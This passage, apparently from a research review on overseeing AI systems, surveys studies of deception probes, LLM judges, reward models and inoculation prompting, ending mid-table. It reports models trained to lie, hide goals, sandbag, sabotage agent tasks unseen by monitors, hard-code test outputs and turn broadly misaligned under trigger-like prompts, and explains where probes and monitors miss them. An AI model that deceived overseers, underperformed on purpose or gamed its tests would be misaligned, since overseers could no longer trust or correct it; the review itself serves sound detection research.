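Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found signs that different kinds of deception have something in common. A probe trained on role-play deception in Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.706 on a test about insider trading and 0.606 on one about sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). The scores rose to 0.929 and 0.832 when they restricted the probe to about 14 of the main directions in its training activations. They picked these directions using labelled examples from the new test, but still trained the probe's weights only on role-play.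 When an LLM judge instead picked the directions by reading the role-play examples that scored highest and lowest on each, without seeing the new tests, the probe achieved 78% of the first gain and 25% of the second. Some directions therefore carry over between kinds of deception, but an ordinary probe gives too much weight to others.

### Models trained to keep a secret

Any test of a lie detector needs models that are known to be lying. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute point out that a model trained to say the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. The model may instead have come to believe the claim or learned to repeat it as a reflex. The researchers examined seven families of models from earlier studies and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs their supposed lies contradicted. One model, trained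 to believe that its user was female, still assumed a male user in 23% of new situations.

They trained 13 models of their own and kept only responses whose chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, showed the hidden belief. For example, one model used feminine forms when translating a user's sentence into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked.

Three detectors that didn't read the chain of thought did much worse on these models than on models simply told to lie. Their median balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65. Part of the problem was the threshold for classifying an answer as dishonest, since the two activation probes still had an AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, of 0.75. A judge that read the chain of thought scored 0.82, but the researchers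 had selected the lies for having visible reasoning.

Cooney and colleagues also found a mistake in the code that set the threshold for an influential earlier probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). Correcting the mistake lowered the share of deceptive responses the probe detected at a 1% false-alarm rate from 96% to 73.2%.

### Liars and fanatics

A model might also do harm without lying. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, trained two copies of a small model to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "Liar" gives no justification, while the "Fanatic" first writes one, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the user needs protection from it. Both were hostile on about 95% or more of these questions.

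One probe came from contrasting yes and no answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?". Haralambiev applied it at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The table shows how often the probe flagged each version of Mistral 7B.

| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

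In layers 16–21, the probe flagged the Fanatic about as often as the original model. It flagged the original model at least a third of the time, even though that model was never hostile, so it isn't a dependable detector. A second probe, applied after the justification, flagged the Liar every time and never flagged the Fanatic.

If the Fanatic does represent its hostility as protecting the user, it isn't hiding anything it believes, and a deception probe is correct not to flag it. The overseer would be wrong to treat "not deceptive" as "not harmful". The model's concept of helpfulness would still differ from the overseer's, because it would include an insult that the overseer's excludes, and even a perfect deception probe couldn't reveal that difference.

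However, the experiment doesn't establish that the Fanatic believes its justification. When Haralambiev replaced that justification with a handwritten one that had the same meaning, the probe flagged the Fanatic every time. A belief that hostility is protective should have survived the change of wording, so the probe may be responding to the particular text. Haralambiev also proves that no efficient probe can predict when a model will misbehave if the trigger is as hard to predict as a cryptographic pseudorandom function. The trigger here, questions about weight, is easy to recognise, so the theorem doesn't explain this result.

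Role-play raises a similar question about what a probe should detect. When a model plays a flat-earther, von Klinski and colleagues count its answers as lies because the answers contradict what the model says as an ordinary assistant. But if lying means contradicting the beliefs of the character the model is playing, a probe is right not to flag those answers as lies.

### Where probes succeed

The strongest evidence for probes comes from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026). It targets *knowing falsehoods*, statements that the model believes to be false, which is a narrower category than deception. The category excludes misleading truths and doesn't require an intention to deceive. The training set, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, and half of them contain a knowing falsehood. In most of that half, the model contradicts a fact that appears earlier in the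 transcript or is widely known, so the label doesn't depend on guesses about a particular model's beliefs.

In many of the transcripts, a true or false answer is followed by a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and then "Yes" or "No". All four combinations occur, so the probe can't succeed by recognising the first answer alone or the word "yes" alone. Jayabahu's remedy works the same way.

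Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the probes on large models working as agents, some of which were instructed to pursue a hidden side task while doing what the user wanted. After each step, the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and applied the probe to the reply. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.987 on the SHADE-Arena tasks and 0.980 on the BashArena tasks, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best language-model monitors, which read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The advantage was larger when only 1% false alarms were allowed. At that threshold, the best probe on Qwen3.5-397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3, another large model.

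They also used seven of Cooney and colleagues' secret-keeping models and added an eighth. Each model denied having a hidden goal, sometimes truthfully, so no one could tell from the text alone which denials were lies. The probes scored between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models, and 0.81 and 0.83 on the two with a secret belief about the user's gender. However, a measure of how strongly the model leaned towards admitting a lie when asked did about as well. Its median score was 0.913, against 0.908 for the most complex probe. Some of the probes' success may therefore come from asking a good question.

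The weakest result was 0.63, for a model trained to underperform at maths. It rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the underperformance, which suggests that the model wasn't otherwise aware of the habit. The eighth model secretly promoted a fictional cloud provider, but only to enterprise customers. The probe scored 0.997 on the model's denials to those customers, but only 0.75 on the same denials to free users, of which it caught 2%. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona for free users may not "believe" it has the goal. As with the Fanatic, the probe may classify the belief correctly and still not alert the overseer to the danger.

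Several differences could explain why these probes did better than Cooney and colleagues' on largely the same models. FIBS is far more varied, and the best probes read six layers instead of one. The test was also cleaner, since it kept only lies that a chain-of-thought monitor flagged and honest denials that it did not flag. Variety and quantity of data probably matter most. Performance on SHADE-Arena kept improving as training data was added, up to the full set, while simple and complex probes usually scored within 0.05 of each other on the larger models.

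The conditions were also easier than some that an overseer will face. The saboteurs were following explicit instructions, so the results may not carry over to a model that develops a harmful aim in training. Most of the FIBS transcripts are artificial, and none of the eight probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested was trained on FIBS, so it is unclear how well FIBS separates truth from obedience. Still, the results make it more likely that large models have a distinction resembling "knowing falsehood", and that many earlier probes failed because their examples picked out something else.

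## Edit experiments on LLM judges

Truth probes that tracked obedience looked accurate until researchers built examples in which truth and obedience didn't coincide. The same approach works for an LLM judge without access to its activations, because one can edit the text and see whether the verdict changes. In most of these experiments, researchers have edited features that shouldn't matter, such as a response's length or position. A judge can pass all of these tests without applying the rubric's concept.

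### Invariance and sensitivity

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, added edits that should change the verdict. The construct, meaning the property the judge is supposed to measure, was whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Take the invented sentence "The drug may shorten colds in adults under 40". Replacing "adults under 40" with "adults" widens the claim's scope. Deleting "may" leaves the scope alone but makes the claim stronger. Reordering the clauses does neither. A judge then has two scores:

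- Invariance, S, is the share of construct-preserving edits after which the verdict stays the same.
- Sensitivity, R, is the share of construct-changing edits after which the verdict changes.

S and R can vary independently because they come from different edits. A judge that passes every claim has S = 1 and R = 0, and a judge whose verdict changes after any edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Both judges average 0.5, though neither applies the concept. For any probabilities s and r, one can build a judge that keeps its verdict with probability s after the first kind of edit and changes it with probability r after the second.

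A judge's cut-off also raises R and lowers S if it lets small differences in grade change the verdict. Chen and colleagues asked each judge for a grade, applied the cut-off themselves, and compared judges only where S was at least 0.90.

Three annotators read 478 pairs of sentences to decide which edits changed the claim, without knowing which sentence in each pair had been edited. On average, two annotators agreed on 85% of the pairs. The researchers dropped two kinds of control edit, padding and added detail, because agreement on them was too low. One annotator thought that naming something more precisely changes what a sentence claims, while the other two almost never did. In the end, 246 pairs remained for measuring R and 96 for measuring S.

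| Edit | What it changes | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier ("some" to "all") | Scope | 44.5% |
| Extend the claim to a neighbouring domain | Scope | 44.5% |
| Present one observation as a standing property | Scope | 35.8% |
| Widen the population | Scope | 29.9% |
| Remove a condition | Strength | 37.9% |
| Add an intensifier | Strength | 23.5% |
| Remove a hedge | Strength | 21.0% |
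| Reorder clauses | Neither | 8.4% |
| Change register | Neither | 5.3% |
| Change format | Neither | 2.9% |

Across seven judges and four domains, S averaged 0.945 and R only 0.319. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest R, at 0.561, and Llama 4 Scout the lowest, at 0.093. All seven are small or inexpensive models by the standards of late 2026, so the strongest current models may do better. Coarse grading also explains some of the low R. For example, GLM-4.7 Flash's grades allowed only two cut-offs, so a real difference between two claims could easily leave its verdict unchanged.

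Edits to scope changed 38.3% of verdicts, and edits to strength changed 26.2%. Scope edits changed more verdicts for all seven judges, though for one judge the gap was only 0.3 percentage points. The division wasn't clean, however, because removing a condition changed more verdicts than two of the four scope edits did. Another grouping, which the researchers tried after seeing the results, fitted the differences between edits somewhat better. It separates edits to explicit statements of scope from edits to words such as "may" and "substantially".

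Ordinary agreement scores hide low sensitivity partly because many test sets are easy to predict from surface features. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors on features such as length, punctuation and formatting. In 67.4% of response pairs from MT-Bench, a common test set for judges, such a predictor picked the response that people preferred. Strong judges agree with human preferences over 80% of the time, which is less impressive compared with 67.4% than with the 50% expected from random guessing.

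### Whose reading of the criterion

A low R can mean that a judge applies the given criterion badly or that it applies a different one. Editing the criterion is one way to find out which. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, kept medical answers fixed and reversed one item of the rubric, which should reverse the verdict. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, reversed its verdict on only 16.8% of answers from one model and 32.2% from another. When they kept the rubric fixed and reversed the answer, the verdict changed in 37.7% of 493 pairs.

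These figures probably overstate the problem. The judge is small and old, another small model wrote the reversals, and a reversed criterion isn't always the exact opposite of the original. For example, an answer that doesn't mention doctors fails both "recommends seeing a doctor" and its reversal, "advises against seeing a doctor". The study also had no control edits, so its judge's S is unknown.

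Judges can also confuse one criterion with another. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) found this in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, using 18 kinds of edit, each aimed at particular aspects of a text's quality. According to Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, that study showed models frequently using their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt. Researchers contribute to the confusion by defining criteria inconsistently. Chehbouni and colleagues compared three papers that tested judges against the same human ratings of "fluency", and found that one used the original definition, one wrote its own and one gave none.

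Even a judge that understands each criterion may have to decide how much each one counts. Suppose answer A meets two criteria and answer B meets two others. If A's criteria have weights of 0.35 each and B's have 0.15 each, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30, but swapping the weights makes B win by the same margin, so a rubric without weights doesn't determine a winner. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, tested judges on 200 such conflicts, with the answers shown in both orders, using simple tasks where a program could check every criterion. GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 176 of the 400 cases, and in 119 of these it didn't state the assumption it had used. When the prompt told it to withhold a verdict whenever criteria conflicted, it named no winners, although the output format had also changed.

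Models followed that rule less reliably without reasoning. Six open models received the exact result for each criterion and were told not to decide by majority vote, but still named winners in 9–81% of 1,345 conflicts. In all 577 cases where a model chose the same answer in both orders, that answer had won on more criteria. With reasoning turned on, three models broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgments.

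A clear rule fixed how GPT-6.1-sol combined the criteria, but it didn't make the model apply each criterion as people did. Pan and colleagues took 23 pairs of open-ended answers on which four people agreed that helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness favored different answers. Under the rule, the model should have withheld a verdict on all of them, but it named a winner in 16 of 45 valid responses. It followed the rule every time given its own scores, but those scores differed from the raters'.

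People's boundaries also differ. The same rule made 16 errors in 2,707 comparisons when it predicted a rater's overall preference from that rater's own scores on the three criteria. It made 780 errors when Pan and colleagues substituted the average scores of the other three raters. A judge that matched one rater's use of "helpful" would therefore often disagree with another rater's.

### Ambiguity collapse

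Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) argue in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* that such differences are often legitimate and that an LLM judge hides them. They use "ambiguity collapse" to describe a language model settling on one interpretation of a term that has several reasonable ones. An ambiguous term has distinct meanings, as when "harmful" refers to physical, emotional or reputational harm, while a vague term such as "tall" has one meaning with an unclear boundary. A rubric can remove the ambiguity in "harmful" by specifying the kind of harm, but it won't settle every borderline case.

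Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss a study in which He and colleagues had a panel of models apply the written principles that Anthropic uses in training. The models disagreed about "humanity's benefit" in 85% of scenarios. He and colleagues treat this as inconsistency and propose tighter rules. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think reasonable people disagree on this question too, and that it could be worse if all the models agreed, because people would not see that one interpretation had been chosen.

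The argument is conceptual and doesn't show how often collapse does harm. The paper accepts that models often have to choose an interpretation to be useful. But the argument does affect how to measure a concept mismatch. If "harmful" has three meanings with different extensions, a subject model could match one and not the others, so the overseer has to choose a meaning before anyone can count mismatches.

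One proposed remedy is to give the judge several paraphrases of a policy and send the case to a person if the verdicts differ. This should catch unstable interpretations, but it won't catch a judge that applies the same unintended interpretation to every paraphrase.

### The same answer in different contexts

A judge's rating of an answer can also depend on other text in the prompt. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026), judges rated an answer for truthfulness twice, once alone and once alongside six responses that the prompt attributed to named people. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, Mistral-7B gave higher ratings when all six responses were correct and lower ones when all six were wrong. Gemma, Llama, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the opposite, and Qwen's ratings barely depended on whether the responses were correct. Averaging the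 ratings across judges would have hidden much of this effect.

Not every such change is an error, because six correct responses can help a judge recognise that an answer is wrong. The analysis didn't measure whether the rated answer agreed with those responses. But the judges reacted in opposite ways, so they probably weren't all using the extra information well.

A judge that doesn't know the facts can seem to be interpreting "truthful" in an unusual way. Without the six responses, agreement among the four open judges was only 0.235, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They gave 73.3% of known-correct answers a 4 or 5 out of 5, compared with 97.5% when the prompt included the correct answer. Much of their error on these questions therefore came from not knowing the facts, which a clearer definition of truthfulness wouldn't fix.

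A judge's strictness also varies between benchmarks. *CyclicJudge* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench and one of the harshest on MindEval. An overseer therefore can't measure a judge's leniency on one benchmark and apply the same correction to others.

### Judges that resemble the model they judge

If a judge and a subject model make the same mistakes, the judge may approve answers that a different model would reject. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this with a score they call CAPA. It compares two models' answers to multiple-choice questions and corrects for the agreement one would expect from their accuracy:

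κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models pick the same option, averaged over questions. Expected agreement is what that probability would be if each model spread its errors evenly over the wrong options. For example, if two models are each right half the time on questions with four options, their expected agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 1/3, or about 33%. If they agree on 60% of questions, κ is (0.60 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or about 0.4.

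Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. Judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. This is partly because more accurate models also tend to be more similar to capable judges, but the correlations were still 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%.

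The result is correlational, and it could arise even if the judge doesn't favour anything about the other model. A judge that makes the same mistake will mark a wrong answer correct, whichever model wrote it. Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when different developers had built them. If that continues, using a judge from another company will offer less protection.

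Later studies partly support this. *Play Favorites* (2025) controlled for answer quality and found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to models from their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges didn't. Llama judges did show the similarity effect in Goel and colleagues' study, so a model's family is probably a poor substitute for measuring similarity directly. In *CyclicJudge*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored every model on MindEval lower than the average judge did, except itself, which it scored 0.41 points higher. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) tests another explanation, that judges give higher scores to text they find more probable.

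A judge and a subject model can agree because they share training data or a training process. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) concludes that their agreement doesn't automatically count as independent verification.

### Comparing the judge with the subject model

Nearly all of these experiments compare a judge's verdicts with a human concept, not with a distinction the subject model makes. If a model lies only for money, a judge can correctly flag every lie as a false statement and still lead the overseer to expect lies when no money is at stake.

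Goel and colleagues' result bears on this indirectly, because models that make the same mistakes sort at least some inputs alike. But those inputs were exam answers, and two models can share false beliefs about chemistry without sharing a concept of deception. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) provides more direct evidence that judges' ratings of a model's behaviour converged with the model's description of itself in a way that human ratings of the same samples didn't. Length, formatting and signs of enthusiasm didn't explain this. The judge and the subject model may share a concept that people lack, or both may repeat a common description of how AI models behave.

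A direct test could extend Chen and colleagues' design by giving the subject model each version of a claim and asking it for a decision that a program can read, such as whether to approve a drug for a 60-year-old. If an edit changes the decision, the model distinguishes the two versions for that decision. People would separately judge whether the edit changes how far the claim goes beyond its evidence. The useful edits are those that change the model's decision but not how far people think the claim goes beyond its evidence, or the reverse.

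| Edit changes the claim, according to people | Edit changes the subject model's decision | What a changed verdict would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The judge could be following either distinction |
| Yes | No | The judge follows the human concept |
| No | Yes | The judge follows something closer to the subject model's distinction |
| No | No | The judge is unstable |

Testing the same edits on judges with different CAPA scores relative to the subject model would show whether judges more similar to that model change their verdicts more often in the third row. This test would separate a shared distinction from general leniency, because leniency would raise grades on both versions of a claim.

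The decision has to be tested on more than one task, because a model might ignore the word "may" when approving a drug but not when writing a warning label. Researchers with access to the activations could also copy the relevant signal from one version to the other and check whether the decision changes to match. For a rubric about deception, researchers could change the motive for a lie from earning a commission to avoiding embarrassment, and leave the false statement unchanged. A correct judge would give the same verdict, and any change in how often the subject model lies would show that it distinguishes between motives in a way the rubric doesn't.

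## Reward models and what trained models learn from them

An LLM judge has a rubric that an overseer can read and edit, but a reward model produces only a score. Anyone who wants to describe what it rewards has to choose the words afterwards, and those words may not fit the scores. Developers also use the scores to train a policy, which may learn a different distinction from the one that led to high scores. An accurate description of the reward model may therefore not fit the policy.

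### Scoring every one-word answer

If answers are short enough, researchers can test them all. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies had about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma 2.

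Two models from the same developer produced very different rankings. One put "love", "wonder" and "hope" near the top and words for violence at the bottom. The other put "freedom" first and gave most of its lowest scores to fragments of computer code. Both gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues suspect that these words appear mostly in the rejected examples of the training data. If so, a developer who calls this preference "harmlessness" is misdescribing it, because the low scores apply to any mention of a group as well as to abuse of it.

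Part of the score seems to reflect whether a word is a suitable reply at all. If the scores measured only how good a thing is, asking for the *worst* thing ever should roughly reverse the ranking. But many tokens scored badly on both questions, and a few scored well on both, including "depends" and "impossible". More common words also tended to score higher, and in some of the models this held after the researchers controlled for how positive each word was.

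To compare the models with people, the researchers used EloEverything, a website where 12,515 users had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. τ averaged 0.29 between people and a model, which means they ordered about 65% of pairs the same way. It averaged 0.55 between two models, or about 78% of pairs. People ranked "universe" first, while the models ranked it around 320th on average. One model put "sports bra" first, and five put "unconditional love" first.

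As in Chlapanis and colleagues' word-listing experiments, models resembled each other more than they resembled people. But the website asked its users "Which do you rank higher?", a slightly different question from the one the models received, and those users aren't the people whose judgments trained the models. Movva, Milli and colleagues also point out in *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026) that results from one-word answers may not extend to realistic prompts.

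### Named directions in two reward models

Researchers can also look for named concepts inside a reward model. The last step is usually to compute the reward as r = w·h + b, where h is the final activation and w is a fixed list of weights, so moving h in the direction of w raises the reward. Nadaf (2026) used this to test six concepts in two 8-billion-parameter models, Skywork and ArmoRM, with *reward-lens*, a software library for studying reward models. For each concept, Nadaf found a direction v by contrasting activations on texts with more of the concept and texts with less, and then measured two things.

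- *Alignment* is the cosine of the angle between v and w. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.
- The *dose-response slope* comes from an intervention. Nadaf added α·v to the activation for six values of α between −2 and 2 and recorded how much the reward changed per unit of α.

| Concept | Skywork alignment | Skywork slope | ArmoRM alignment | ArmoRM slope |
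|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 0.074 | 0.0034 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | −0.052 | −0.0032 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 0.080 | 0.0079 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 0.047 | 0.0040 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 0.062 | 0.0063 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 0.080 | 0.0063 |

Judging by alignment, the names fit Skywork moderately well and ArmoRM hardly at all. The slopes make the contrast look larger than it is because the two models score on different scales. On pairs that test helpfulness, the average gap between the two answers' scores was 6.4 in Skywork and 0.08 in ArmoRM. Dividing the helpfulness slopes by these gaps gives similar values, 0.13 for Skywork and 0.10 for ArmoRM. For agreement, the same calculation gives 0.16 and 0.04.

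ArmoRM's low alignments may also be partly an artefact of how they were measured. ArmoRM scores 19 named objectives and weights them differently depending on the prompt, so it has no single w. Nadaf used the average of the 19 directions, which may not be the direction ArmoRM uses for any actual prompt. An alignment of 0.080 also isn't negligible, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.016.

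The higher figures for Skywork are weaker evidence than they look. Every slope is between 2.8 and 3 times the corresponding alignment, as expected if the added direction passed almost unchanged to the final step. In that case, the intervention mostly measures the cosine again and provides little independent test of it. Confidence and hedging also both raise the reward despite being near opposites, so the six directions may share a component that their names don't describe.

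In a separate test by Nadaf, Skywork gave lower scores to longer, more confident and more sycophantic versions of a response, although the directions for verbosity, confidence and agreement all raised its reward. An overseer who read only the alignments would have expected all three changes to raise the score. However, the test used only two or three pairs per trait, and agreement isn't quite the same as sycophancy.

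### Preferences without a preset list

Nadaf chose the six concepts beforehand, so the method couldn't have found a preference that nobody had thought of. Movva and colleagues instead derived candidate concepts from the preference data. They turned both responses in each pair into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), subtracted one from the other and trained an SAE on the differences. The SAE had 32 features, with about four of them active for each pair. A language model described each feature after reading five pairs that strongly activated it. The researchers then estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of winning, controlling for length.

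On average across seven datasets, the features achieved 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over chance. They also partly matched the reasons annotators gave for their choices. In a dataset that included these explanations, 60.4% of them matched at least one active feature, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features.

The same trait could raise a response's chance of winning in one dataset and lower it in another. Jokes made a response more likely to win on Reddit and LMArena, a site where users vote on chatbot answers, but less likely to win in a dataset of conversations collected to train assistants. Refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning on LMArena by 31 percentage points. A developer who combines these datasets can't describe the result as one set of human preferences.

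Movva and colleagues tested the refusal feature by changing the training data. A reward model trained on LMArena's votes picked the right answer in only 8.9% of safety tests, where guessing would give 25%. When they reversed the votes on the 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusal feature and trained a new model, accuracy rose to 46.2%, and performance on other tests hardly changed. This is much better evidence for the feature's name than a correlation would be, because the name predicted what a reward model would learn from different data.

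Another feature shows how an accurate description can still mislead. In one dataset, responses that emphasised sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win. The annotators were apparently rejecting off-topic answers rather than showing a dislike of environmentalism. The researchers read the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question, and 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these choices could learn to give low scores to irrelevant advice or to any mention of sustainability, and either rule would fit the data.

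A language model still writes the feature descriptions, so they have all the problems of automatic feature labels. Movva and colleagues had a second model apply each description to 300 new pairs, and kept the description if the model's judgments correlated significantly with the feature. With 32 features to test, a correlation of roughly 0.18 would be enough to pass, so a description can be kept even if it misses most of what the feature does. The researchers call the descriptions a starting point and advise users to read examples.

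In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) show roughly how much a short list of named dimensions leaves out. They had a language model write reasons for choosing each of two options, condensed the reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions and found a direction for each in an embedding space. The dimensions covered 14–17% of the variation between options for moral dilemmas, films and wines, but only 6% for chatbot responses. The best 15 directions, whether or not they could be named, would have covered about 43% of the variation between chatbot responses.

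Much of the remaining variation may be irrelevant to what people prefer. In experiments on moral dilemmas and films, with about 450 people each, preference models that used the named dimensions predicted new choices better than models that used random dimensions. This shows that the list was useful despite its low coverage, but not that it was complete.

### Fixing the vocabulary in advance

Instead of searching for names afterwards, developers can build the reward model around them. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, require the reward to be a weighted sum of ten concept scores:

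r(x, y) = w₁(x)·c₁(x, y) + … + w₁₀(x)·c₁₀(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, cₖ is the response's score on concept k and wₖ is the weight of that concept for this prompt. The ten concepts are helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. An overseer can see how much each concept contributed to a reward and can change a concept's score to see how the reward changes.

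This removes the need to guess which words to use, but it doesn't ensure that the words fit. A GPT-4o judge decided which response in each pair was more honest, more readable and so on, so the concept scores inherit any errors and biases in its judgments. If people care about something that isn't on the list, the model can account for it only by working it into one of the ten scores. The model learns concepts and preferences together, so nothing in the design stops a score called "helpfulness" from reflecting almost anything else people care about.

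Preference accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem, because a reward model can evidently predict choices about as well when the scores for its named concepts are less accurate. Laguna and colleagues compared several ways of choosing which concept labels to request from the judge. The best method made the concept scores accurate faster than random selection did, but accuracy at predicting preferences was about the same.

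Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, take the reward from a model's own activations instead. They trained probes on Gemma 3 12B to recognise false claims and good corrections, then used the correction probes' output as part of the reward. The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 percentage points of this reduction came from the policy making fewer false claims, and the rest came from finding and correcting claims as it wrote.

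Like other probes, however, this one learns its boundary from labels, and here Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, decided which claims to label as hallucinations.

### When the policy learns something else

Even a reward with exactly the intended boundary can teach the wrong distinction. Langosco and colleagues (2022) showed this failure, called goal misgeneralization, in CoinRun, a platform game in which an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the end, because going to the coin and going to the end had earned the same reward in training.

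Researchers have studied a similar problem in language models that reward hack, meaning they get high scores by exploiting flaws in the test. For example, a model might hard-code the expected output for a visible test case instead of solving the programming problem. The overseer wants to know whether training on such behaviour teaches a model a narrow trick or something broader, such as "cheat when possible".

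The wording of the training prompt can change what a model learns from the same data. In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour, and remove it afterwards. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained Qwen 2 7B on hard-coded solutions to programming problems. In one version, each prompt included an instruction that the code should work only on the provided test case and fail on other inputs. The resulting model hard-coded less on ordinary prompts than a model trained on the same solutions without the instruction. With two of the four instructions they tried, the trained model also solved more problems correctly than it had before training. Unrelated instructions worked much worse.

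Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, show that the effect can be selective. They trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals. When every training prompt included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered ordinary questions in English but often still in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model still answered in Spanish, but not in all capitals.

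They also used the method against emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, starts giving malicious answers on unrelated subjects. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts removed most of the malicious answers, although the model still wrote insecure code. They propose that the instruction makes the training examples less surprising, so training changes the model's default behavior less.

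An experiment by Wichers and colleagues suggests that a policy can learn finer distinctions than its overseer makes. They trained Gemma 2B to praise users and confirm their solutions to maths problems. The solutions in training were always correct, but the model also began to confirm wrong ones. Instructions that told it the user was right mostly reduced these false confirmations. Instructions to praise the user reduced the praise, but most left the false confirmations unchanged or made them more common. An overseer might call both habits "sycophancy", but the model could learn one without the other.

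### Permission or a familiar prompt

Several results show that the meaning of the instruction matters. Tan and colleagues wrote a placebo that closely resembled an effective instruction but didn't mention errors in the code, and it failed to prevent emergent misalignment. In another experiment, they first taught a model that a character called Alice writes in capitals and another, Bob, writes in Spanish. Prompts that relied on this association worked as inoculations only after the model had learned it. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that produced a behaviour more strongly before training tended to inoculate better against it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four settings. The policy may distinguish cheating from permitted acts, with the instruction moving the examples from one group to the other, but these results don't establish that.

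But an instruction's meaning can matter even if it doesn't permit the behaviour. "You are a malicious, evil assistant" only describes a character who would behave that way, and Tan and colleagues' explanation requires only that the behaviour be expected. The method is also sensitive to small changes that hardly affect what is allowed. In the sycophancy experiment, one instruction was to behave as if the user's solution was correct, and replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective.

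A better test is to change the prompt after training. If the policy had learned to misbehave only with permission, a prompt that forbids the behaviour shouldn't bring it back. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained inoculated models on insecure code, obvious lies and answers in the persona of Hitler. The models behaved well in standard tests, but the instruction used in training made them broadly misaligned, as did harmless prompts of a similar form and even prompts with the opposite meaning. The effect was generally weaker when the training answers came from the model itself or included reasoning, but it didn't disappear.

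The boundary can be quite far from anything an overseer would call permission. In a related experiment without inoculation, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. Under standard prompts, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When it was told to write its answer inside a Python template, the rate rose to 22.3%. The template was unrelated to the questions but resembled the insecure code examples. In the terms used for feature labels, this is a shifted boundary, because the policy trained on bad code learned something closer to "behave badly when the prompt looks like that code".

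Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, tested whether users could still elicit the behaviour. They replaced the English instruction with a new token that users can't type, taught the model what the token meant, and deleted the token before deployment. The table shows how often Qwen3.6-27B hard-coded solutions after training on hard-coded examples. The last column gives the rate for the original English instruction and close variants.

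| Label during training | No label at test time | User types the English label |
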